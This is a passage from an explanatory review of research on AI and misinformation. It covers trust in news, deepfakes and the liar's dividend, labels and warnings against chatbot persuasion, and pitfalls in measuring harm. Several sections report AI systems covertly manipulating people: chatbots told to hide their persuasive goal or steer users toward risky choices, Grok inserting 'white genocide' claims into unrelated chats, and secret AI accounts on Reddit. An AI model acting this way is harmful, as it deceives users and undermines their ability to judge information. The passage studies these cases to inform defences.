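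The trust question doesn't mention AI, and the timing makes AI an unlikely main cause of the decline. Trust stayed at 40% for three years while chatbots spread quickly, and fell only in 2026. In the United States, it also fell sharply in a year when chatbot use for news did not grow. However, chatbot use is a poor measure of how many AI-made fakes people see on social media, and those fakes could also affect trust.

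Many other things changed at the same time. The Reuters Institute points to political instability and divisive elections in the countries where trust fell most, such as the Philippines and Peru, and to politicians' attacks on journalists. Trust in government leaders fell too. In the five countries with the largest drops, trust in individual news brands changed much less than trust in news overall, so people may be reacting to the general state of public information. AI could be part of that. Worry about fake news rose by at least 4 points in every Western European country surveyed, and the institute links this to political misinformation and deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, audio or images of things that never happened).

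The institute also expects trust to fall as people get more of their news from social media, because only 22% trust the news they see there. But this shift seems too slow to explain much of a single year's drop. The share of people using social media and video networks for news rose by 3 percentage points. If these new users became 15 points less likely to trust news (the gap between 37% and 22%), overall trust would fall by only about half a point (0.03 × 15).

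Surveys that ask people directly about AI have a different weakness. They show what people fear, but people may be wrong about how AI is affecting other people's trust, or even their own. For example, heise's *Europeans* describes a spring 2025 poll of 12,086 voters in twelve countries, many of whom saw AI fakes as a threat to trust in political institutions.

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to isolate the effect of AI. The researchers worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, to give 17,199 of its readers one of two quizzes. One showed pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other asked where similar pictures had been taken. The AI quiz was much harder, with 28% of answers correct compared with 88% on the other quiz.

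Taking the AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations but reduced their trust in news outlets and social media platforms by only about 0.05. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about 0.02 points from 2.9 out of 3. But among the roughly 6,000 readers the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, they were about 1 percentage point more likely to have kept their subscription, or roughly a third less likely to have cancelled.

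These readers therefore said they trusted the newspaper slightly less but relied on it slightly more. Campante and colleagues suggest that when all sources become less certain, the most reliable ones become more valuable. But 94% of the participants already subscribed to a newspaper they trusted, so people without such a source may respond differently. A follow-up survey in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation.

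### Doubting true content

Warning people about AI fakes can make them more suspicious without making them better at spotting fakes. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about making political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four faked with AI. Each had a headline and a picture, and participants said whether the event had really happened.

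People who had watched the video had 16% higher odds of calling a news item fake than people who saw no video. For an item that half of people would otherwise call fake, this is an increase of about 4 percentage points. The effect did not differ detectably between genuine and fake news. People's ability to tell the two apart, measured on a scale where 0 means no ability, was 0.12 without the video and 0.14 with it.

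The increase in suspicion is less certain than it appears from these figures. The analysis treated about 7,200 ratings as independent, although each person gave eight. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated one score for each person's tendency to answer "fake", the differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.117).

There is stronger evidence that labelling content as AI-made lowers belief in it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants seemed to assume that AI had done all the work without human supervision. But they did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Labelling headlines "false" had an effect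 three times as large, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*.

Distrust of content labelled as AI-generated doesn't seem to spread far beyond the labelled item. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Half saw a note at the end attributing the article to ChatGPT. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 points on a 0–100 scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but had no clear effect on support for it or on general concern about misinformation.

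Telling people beforehand that AI can write news articles made the label matter less, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had expected. The distrust may therefore fade as AI-written text becomes familiar, although the experiment, run in 2024, did not follow anyone over time. Labels may also have little effect on persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

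AI can also cast doubt on true information by wrongly labelling it false. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people an LLM's verdicts on political headlines. The LLM correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the LLM mislabelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

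Catching 90% of false headlines is, by itself, weak evidence that a fact-checker is accurate, since one that called every headline false would catch them all. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but many tests of them, such as NPR's test of foreign propaganda, also don't show how often they would reject a true story.

Whether AI or a human wrote a news item seems to matter very little when readers aren't told which. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed people in 27 European countries eight headlines about the war in Ukraine, four written by AI and four by humans. Half of the eight were fake. People consistently rated the fake headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, with minimal differences between AI and human headlines.

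Press coverage made this result sound worse than it was. Politis' *Can You Trust What You See Online?* presents it as a sign of the challenge that the 27,000 participants took nearly half of the AI-generated headlines to be real. But half of the headlines were real, so a participant who judged them all correctly would also have called half of them real. The useful figure is the difference in belief between the real and fake headlines.

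Outside experiments, people often doubt a recording for reasons unrelated to AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a 2026 study of deepfakes in Sudan, analysed comments on a tweet containing an AI-generated recording related to the country's conflict. Distrust of the source was the most common reason for doubt, appearing in 37% of comments, while only 10.3% mentioned AI. The doubters were right about this recording, but distrust of the source would also have led them to reject a genuine one.

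### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes give people caught on camera a new excuse, because they can claim the footage is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of falsely dismissing real evidence this way the "liar's dividend". In the main test of this idea, *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans between 2021 and 2022.

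Each participant read a transcript or watched a video of a real embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each main party. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false, while others saw no response. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

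| Politician's response | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's hard to know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

False denials worked consistently against written reports. In the 2021 experiment, among people who read the transcript, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. False denials worked against video in only one of four tests. Schiff and colleagues think people find video harder to dismiss, but they note that the wording may also have mattered, because politicians denied that the written story was true but had to claim that somebody had fabricated the video.

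The lie did not reduce trust in the media in general. Belief in the scandal fell only in the last experiment, from 44% to about 36%. That experiment asked more clearly whether the politician had made the remark. Some people may therefore have supported the politician more without believing the lie.

It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend depends on AI or misinformation at all. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing, but they describe it only as at least as effective as a simple denial. If a simple denial works about as well, politicians don't need deepfakes to benefit from lying. The right measure of AI's contribution is how much more an excuse involving AI helps them than an ordinary denial does.

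A newer experiment found a large liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but their trust in the media did not change.

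However, the comparison with an apology exaggerates how much the lie helps. An apology admits the offence, so the 1.2 points combine the benefit of lying with the damage from confessing. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from people believing the video was manipulated. The experiment shows that a deepfake claim can make people doubt a genuine video, but not that the claim would help a politician more than staying silent, which was the comparison in the earlier video experiments.

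A false claim that evidence is fake may be useful in court even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that AI cloned the voice. The judges may eventually reject the claim, but prosecutors could still have to spend time and money proving that the recording is genuine.

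### Is trust moving to AI?

Few people say they trust AI for news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 20% trusted chatbots' answers, while 37% trusted news overall. Even so, the share using chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10%. In Britain, 6% trusted the answers and 4% used chatbots for news each week.

People can use a source more without trusting it more. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news, at 54%, although only 22% of people trust news on social media. The Reuters Institute thinks convenience outweighs people's doubts, and the same could be true of chatbots. Chatbot users say they like being able to ask follow-up questions.

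Chatbots mostly seem to add to people's other news sources rather than replace them. Only 1% of people call chatbots their main source of news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. Those who use chatbots for news tend to be unusually interested in news and follow many outlets. Of these users, 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, and checking the story is one of their reasons. But people may overstate how often they check.

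The 10% figure also understates how much people rely on AI, because it covers only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and leaves out the AI summaries in search results. And the experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that people often follow an AI they rate as unreliable.

The strongest evidence is that AI use is growing and that distrust of AI is widespread. None of the evidence establishes that trust is moving from news to AI. The survey compares averages from different years, so it cannot show whether the people losing trust in news are the ones turning to chatbots.

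### Is lower trust always a loss?

People's beliefs become more accurate when they stop trusting an unreliable source. The survey doesn't measure how accurate people's news is, so we can't tell from it whether the 37% who trust the news are too many or too few. Falling trust does harm when people start rejecting true information.

When most of what people read is true, as Tulin and colleagues believe it is, general suspicion makes them reject more true items than false ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 news items are false, and a warning about AI makes people 4 percentage points more likely to reject any item, roughly the effect in their experiment. Readers would reject 2 more false items and 38 more true ones. The warning would be worthwhile only if believing a false item did more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a true one (38 / 2).

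The balance changes when falsehoods are common. If half of the rumours after a disaster are false, the same warning would lead people to reject 20 more false items and 20 more true ones. The warning would then be worthwhile if believing a false rumour did even slightly more harm than rejecting a true one. Someone told to evacuate might reasonably think rejecting a true message is worse, since ignoring a real evacuation order could be fatal.

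These calculations assume that people reject what they doubt without checking it. Doubt is more useful when it leads them to check. The German newspaper experiment gives some reason for hope, because readers who had learned how hard AI images are to spot went to a reliable source more often.

More scepticism would also be justified if AI were making public information less accurate. In the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet*, Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, warns of "careless speech", confident AI text with subtle errors that could gradually spread through shared records such as Wikipedia. That would give readers reason to be warier even of text that looks harmless. David Caswell, who develops AI products for news organisations, expects platforms to filter out most low-quality AI content, as email services learned to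 do with spam. In that case, much of the bad content would never reach readers, and extra wariness would mostly make them doubt things that are true.

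## Which protections keep people from being misled?

A protection against misleading AI should improve people's discernment, the gap between how much they believe true claims and how much they believe false ones. Suppose that, on a 0–100 scale, people's average belief is 50 for some false claims and 70 for some true ones, and a warning about AI lowers both by 10 points. Discernment is still 20 points, so the warning has made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false, even though the drop in belief in the false claims looks like a success by itself. If belief in the true claims had fallen only to 68, discernment would have risen to 28 points.

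Most experiments on protections can't measure discernment, because they include only true or only false claims, or only honest or only misleading persuaders.

### A short warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of a few sentences in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that LLMs make honest mistakes but can also be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked with an AI that was trying to change their political views.

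In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as gun sales or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference (a 3.5-point reduction). Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

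The reduction looks smaller when the researchers pool the results in points. Warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change among people who saw no warning.

The two answers differ because the AI moved people much further on some topics than on others. Orchinik and Rand got 48.1% by dividing the reduction on each topic by how far unwarned people had moved on that topic, then averaging the percentages. The 2.06 and the 8.42 are separate averages that weight the topics differently. Suppose unwarned people move 4 points on a topic with a large sample and 16 points on a topic with a small one, and a warning halves both movements. The average percentage reduction is 50%. The reductions in points are 2 and 8, which average 2.6 if the large sample gets nine-tenths of the weight. If the average movement counts both topics equally, it is 10 points,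 and dividing 2.6 by 10 makes the warning appear to remove only 26% of the movement.

The 48.1% is the better summary if the warning removes a similar proportion of the effect on every topic. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the proportion varied, but the second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning, so it could easily have missed a difference. Both percentages may be too low, because the 8.42 points may include movement that the AI didn't cause and a warning couldn't prevent. The AI usually argued against people's starting views, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer a second time.

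Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points more on a 100-point scale among people who saw a warning than among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval rules out an extra drop of more than about 2.4 points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people became more discerning. Most of the topics were matters of opinion, and Orchinik and Rand point out that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. They also didn't test whether the warning weakens helpful persuasion. The warning appeared only once, just before a single conversation, and people who saw it every day might stop reading it.

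### Warnings against a truthful AI

A different warning, about political bias, did weaken helpful persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed it to stay truthful. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by only 0.86 points among people who had read that the model's training data favoured the other party and seen a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. The warning therefore reduced the persuasive effect by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). Trust in AI also fell slightly.

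People who saw this warning wrote more and argued more with the AI. Arguing back protects people when the AI is wrong, but here the AI was correcting their misconceptions, and arguing helped them keep those beliefs. Orchinik and Rand's warning was much less partisan, so it may do less damage. Corrections worked better after a neutral message that mentioned bias and AI companies' efforts to fix it than after either of two partisan warnings.

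A general warning about AI, like general suspicion of the news, can do harm when most of what people hear is true. If an AI usually moves people towards the truth, a warning that halves the effect of every conversation also halves the average gain in accuracy. This is a good reason to warn people about chatbots that are set up to persuade them, rather than put the same warning on every chatbot.

Warnings can help with factual questions, at least easy ones. In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. An AI assistant gave advice but made systematic mistakes. People followed its wrong advice less often when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements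 mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the third experiment, people who received the warning and used the faulty AI still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

### Why a label fails where a warning works

Telling people that AI wrote a message seems to do little to reduce its influence. The main evidence is the policy-message experiment that Hedrih described, reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The arguments had an average effect of nearly 10 points, and an AI label changed that effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

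The label may have been unusually flattering, since it credited an "expert AI model" trained in US policy. Gallegos and colleagues also chose little-discussed policies on which people would be open to persuasion. A blunter label or a more divisive subject could produce a different result.

However, a plainer label also failed in a live conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment from July 2026, days before the European Union's AI Act began requiring chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the label along with the chatbot's goal and its actual instructions, including the instruction to hide that goal.

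Opinions shifted by 12.6 points when the chatbot had no AI label and 13.1 points when it had one, but only 6.3 points when people knew its goal. People who knew the goal also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests that the label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI, which at least 98% of participants in every group recognised.

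That can't be the whole explanation, because the label gave many people in the study by Gallegos and colleagues new information. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message. A better explanation is that knowing who wrote an argument does little to help readers judge whether it is good. They can judge the evidence in the same way whether a person or an AI collected it. But knowing that the writer wants to change their mind gives them a reason to ask what evidence is missing. In the British experiment, people who knew the chatbot's goal reported looking for flaws and mentally arguing against it more than the others did.

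Knowing that the other side is an AI may even make people argue less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued against people's views on questions such as the best time of day to exercise. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. Neither of the two labelling experiments found a clear increase in persuasion, so this effect may depend on the topic or on what people would otherwise assume.

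Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning where a picture came from changes its value as evidence, while the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

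Warning people about an AI's bias may not protect them from it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which an AI suggested biased ways to finish people's sentences as they wrote about social issues. Their own attitudes moved towards the AI's. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people beforehand or afterwards made no difference. Participants generally didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. The suggested words also appeared in their own writing, so they had no opponent to argue with.

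### Playing the part of a model

Training could prepare people for persuasion that comes without a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of an LLM in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers and choose between replies to earn a reward. They also learn how a model picks up stereotypes and persuasive techniques. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

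Each of the 274 participants then chatted with one of three persuasive chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, and the second tried to get money from them by any means, without a specific cause. The third, a hotel-booking assistant, promoted "featured" hotels.

| What the chatbot wanted | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the training |
|---|---|---|
| A charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
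| Money for no specific cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| A booking at a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, after adjusting for people's backgrounds and the type of chatbot. The share of people who were persuaded fell by 11.2 percentage points, a relative drop of about 19% rather than 42%. The odds estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a 1% to a 66% reduction. Training had no significant effect for any of the three chatbots when each was analysed separately.

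The training seems to have made people more reluctant to give money but no better at judging which requests deserved it. It reduced donations to a real charity by 6.7 percentage points and payments to a malicious chatbot, which had no good reason to ask for money, by 6.2 points. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those with training gave more to the charity and less to the malicious chatbot. But only 22 people agreed to pay the malicious chatbot, and nobody in the study spent real money.

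It isn't clear why the training worked. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasts.

### Help during the conversation

Protections can also be built into the chat. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. About half used an interface that tagged manipulative replies. They could click on a reply to see which words used a tactic such as flattery, and what hidden aim the tactic might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points in the AI's favour without the tags and 3.3 points with them.

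This large effect depended on information that a real user wouldn't have. The AI planned its tactics before writing each reply, and the interface took the tags from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed with each other only moderately, and an LLM's answers barely matched theirs. A version that worked without the AI's plan would miss some manipulation and wrongly flag some honest advice. The experiment can't show how much harm those false alarms would do, because the AI was manipulative in every conversation.

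A simpler option is to help people check the answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information. A small warning icon did not reduce their trust in it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and about half clicked it when checking was optional. The chatbot's information was always false, so this experiment doesn't measure discernment either.

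### Who would have to act?

Changing the model can protect people who ignore warnings and never check anything, and some of the best evidence of improved discernment comes from this approach. Costello and colleagues found that instructing an AI to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but left it almost as good at debunking them. However, somebody has to choose to give that instruction.

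| Protection | Who would have to adopt it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Chatbot companies, schools or public bodies | May weaken good advice too |
| Disclosure of the chatbot's goal | The organisation using it to persuade | That organisation may lie |
| Training | Users, with help from schools or employers | Takes time, and may weaken good advice too |
| Tags on manipulative replies | Chatbot companies | Nobody can yet detect the tactics reliably from text |
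| Button for checking answers | Chatbot companies | Many people won't click it |
| Instruction to be accurate | Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions | Still allows misleading use of true facts |
| Refusal to argue for falsehoods | The model's developer | People can use a different model |

An honest company whose chatbot sometimes makes mistakes has good reason to instruct the model to be accurate, make its answers easy to check and give users feedback on its errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, such feedback helped people recognise an unreliable adviser. A campaign that wants to mislead voters will do none of this voluntarily. The developer can still hinder it by building refusals into the model, but the campaign may find another model that complies.

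People facing a dishonest campaign therefore need protections that work without the campaign's cooperation. Someone else can provide general warnings and training, and people can make a habit of judging whether a claim is true when they first see it, which weakens the effect of repetition. But users have to make an effort to apply these protections in every conversation, including the many in which the AI is right.

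A law could instead require campaigns to disclose what their chatbots are trying to do. The European Union already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, but that rule doesn't cover chatbots. The AI Act's disclosure duty does cover chatbots, but it requires only the kind of information that made no difference in the British experiment, whereas information about the chatbot's goal did make a difference. Regulators would also need the power to inspect a chatbot's real instructions, because a campaign willing to mislead voters could publish false ones.

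## How can researchers avoid overstating or understating the harm?

Warnings and laws about persuasive AI depend on estimates of the harm. Underestimating it leaves people unprotected, while overestimating it can cause excessive alarm, which may reduce trust in accurate news, as *Misinformation reloaded?* warned in 2023. Many of these mistakes come from how researchers design and report their experiments, so readers can learn to look for them.

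### What makes the effect look too large

A relative gain can grow while the effect almost disappears. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their comparison of AI and human persuaders months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. AI was therefore 77% more persuasive than humans at first and 375% more persuasive at follow-up, although its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The second percentage is nearly meaningless because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The 51% gain from training in the 2025 experiments, which was 3 points, is a milder example of a percentage making an effect look large. Researchers can avoid this by reporting both effects in points beside the percentage.

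Comparing people only before and after a conversation gives the AI credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose researchers recruit people who rate their belief in a rumour at 80 or more out of 100. Some of them will have picked an unusually high number that day, so the group's average might fall from 88 to 84 without any persuasion. Researchers can measure this fall with a randomly assigned control group. If the average drops to 80 among people who talk to a chatbot that debunks the rumour, the chatbot's effect is 4 points rather than 8.

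Researchers also usually pay participants to concentrate. For their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people through Prolific at about £12 an hour and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. This is a sensible way to measure how a conversation affects someone who takes part in it, but a campaign can't exclude inattentive voters. A better guide to a campaign's influence is the average effect on everyone it approaches, including people who decline or leave early.

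Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. To limit or detect this, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, uses a broad cover story, analyses text that participants write naturally as part of the task, and asks them at the end what they thought the study was about. It also cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects, so the problem may be smaller than many researchers fear.

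Researchers can also measure opinions again later. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 could be real persuasion that faded, participants being polite at the time, or some of both. A later survey also keeps researchers from presenting an effect measured within minutes as permanent, provided they plan the survey from the start and report how many people did not return.

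Publication bias can inflate the results of a whole field, as it has in research on repetition. Suppose a chatbot's true effect is 2 points, and many small studies each estimate it with a standard error of 2. Only estimates above about 3.9 points will be statistically significant in the chatbot's favour, and those estimates will average about 5. If journals print only the significant results, readers will think the chatbot is two and a half times as persuasive as it is. Researchers can prevent this by registering every study in advance and publishing it regardless of the result.

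Some of the most alarming results come from models that researchers had instructed to mislead people. Chatbots do sometimes push a misleading message outside the laboratory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) introduces its experiment with an episode from May 2025, when xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. But an experiment with misleading instructions measures what a model can do when someone misuses it. To learn what the model usually does, researchers need another group that talks to the model under its ordinary instructions.

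### What makes the effect look too small

Research on AI goes out of date quickly. Tappin's mid-2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* notes that most research on whether chatbots make people better informed used versions of ChatGPT that were a year or two old. Researchers should name the exact model and publish the instructions they gave it, so that others can repeat the experiment with a newer one.

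An average can hide a few people whom the AI affected strongly, so researchers can also report the share of people whose views changed a lot, minus the share in the control group whose views changed that much.

Even this check misses very rare harms. If none of an experiment's 2,000 participants is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (3 / 2,000, a standard approximation for the upper 95% limit). Among 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. Bengio and colleagues mention cases, still under investigation, of delusions and suicide after long interactions with chatbots. An ordinary persuasion experiment is far too small to show whether chatbots cause such cases, so its average result shouldn't reassure anyone about them.

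Summaries often report a result that isn't statistically significant as "no effect". Velez and colleagues had an assistant covertly argue about universal basic income for eight weeks. When they treated one survey question as a vote on the policy, the covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That range is consistent with no effect, but also with one large enough to decide a close referendum. The study does rule out a gain of 10 points, which is more useful to report than "no effect".

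A shift too small to notice in any one person can still matter if an assistant has hundreds of millions of users. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally for reporting how many people a message reaches alongside its effect.

Counting only deliberate persuasion leaves out people whom chatbots mislead by mistake. *Misinformation reloaded?* mostly set such mistakes aside, and it called the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation "entirely speculative". Bengio and colleagues report that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, but that figure excludes wrong answers in private chats. Researchers can find these errors by asking ordinary assistants the questions that people usually ask them.

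### Compared with what?

The size of an effect depends on what it is compared with. In an experiment with 8,221 people that Bengio and colleagues summarise, AI-written propaganda had an effect of 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda had an effect of 23. A journalist could accurately report either that AI propaganda changes many minds or that it works slightly less well than existing propaganda. Four of the seven experiments in the same summary do not compare AI with humans, so they can support only the first kind of claim.

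Suppose people talk to a campaign's chatbot about a new railway, and afterwards their support for it averages 60 out of 100. The table compares this result with those of four invented comparison groups.

| What the comparison group met | Its average support | Chatbot's effect | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message about the railway | 50 | +10 points | Chatbot shifts opinions by 10 points |
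| A human canvasser | 56 | +4 points | Chatbot beats canvassers |
| A video advertisement | 59 | +1 point | Chatbot barely beats an advert |
| The news and posts they would otherwise have seen | 61 | −1 point | Chatbot persuades less than ordinary media |

All four headlines would be true. Comparing the chatbot with no message shows whether it can persuade anyone at all. Comparing it with a canvasser or an advertisement helps a campaign decide how to spend its money. Tappin argues that to learn how chatbots affect society, we have to compare them with whatever people would have done otherwise.

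That comparison can remove an apparent benefit as well as an apparent harm. Tappin describes two experiments in which people explored questions about American crime rates and vaccine safety using ChatGPT, using an ordinary internet search, or not at all. ChatGPT users had more accurate views afterward than people who looked nothing up, but the experiments found no difference between ChatGPT and the search. In other studies, reading material from expert bodies sometimes left people better informed than using a chatbot did.

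The same reasoning applies to misleading persuasion. Political advertisements are often selective, so a chatbot that makes some false claims might leave voters better or worse informed than the advertising it replaces. Nobody yet knows what chatbots mostly replace. The answer is easier to guess for shopping. Salvi and colleagues compared their persuasive chatbot with a search page that displayed sponsored books prominently, as online shops already do.

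The choice of comparison may soon matter in court. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI that leads people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and causes significant harm. Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines seem to specify what "otherwise" means. The word could refer to using no AI, using a different version of the same AI or getting information from somewhere else. A company might have broken the law under one reading but not another.

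### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificial conditions of paid surveys by testing AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

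The team's draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three kinds of AI comment, which the researchers randomly assigned to posts. Generic comments used only the post itself. Personalised comments also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 comments and an AI judge picked the best one.

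Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans and that its performance was approaching "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks".

The comparison with humans can't support such a claim. The three kinds of AI comment were randomly assigned, so they can be compared fairly, and that comparison shows no clear benefit from personalisation. But human users chose which posts to answer, while the AI skipped any post that required knowledge of recent events. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the rate for generic comments would fall from 17% to about 8%, though the human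 rate might fall too. A delta records what someone wrote in public soon after reading a comment, so it doesn't show whether their new opinion lasted.

The summary also suggests that AI accounts could blend seamlessly into online communities, because no forum user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. However, Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the team's 34 accounts within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

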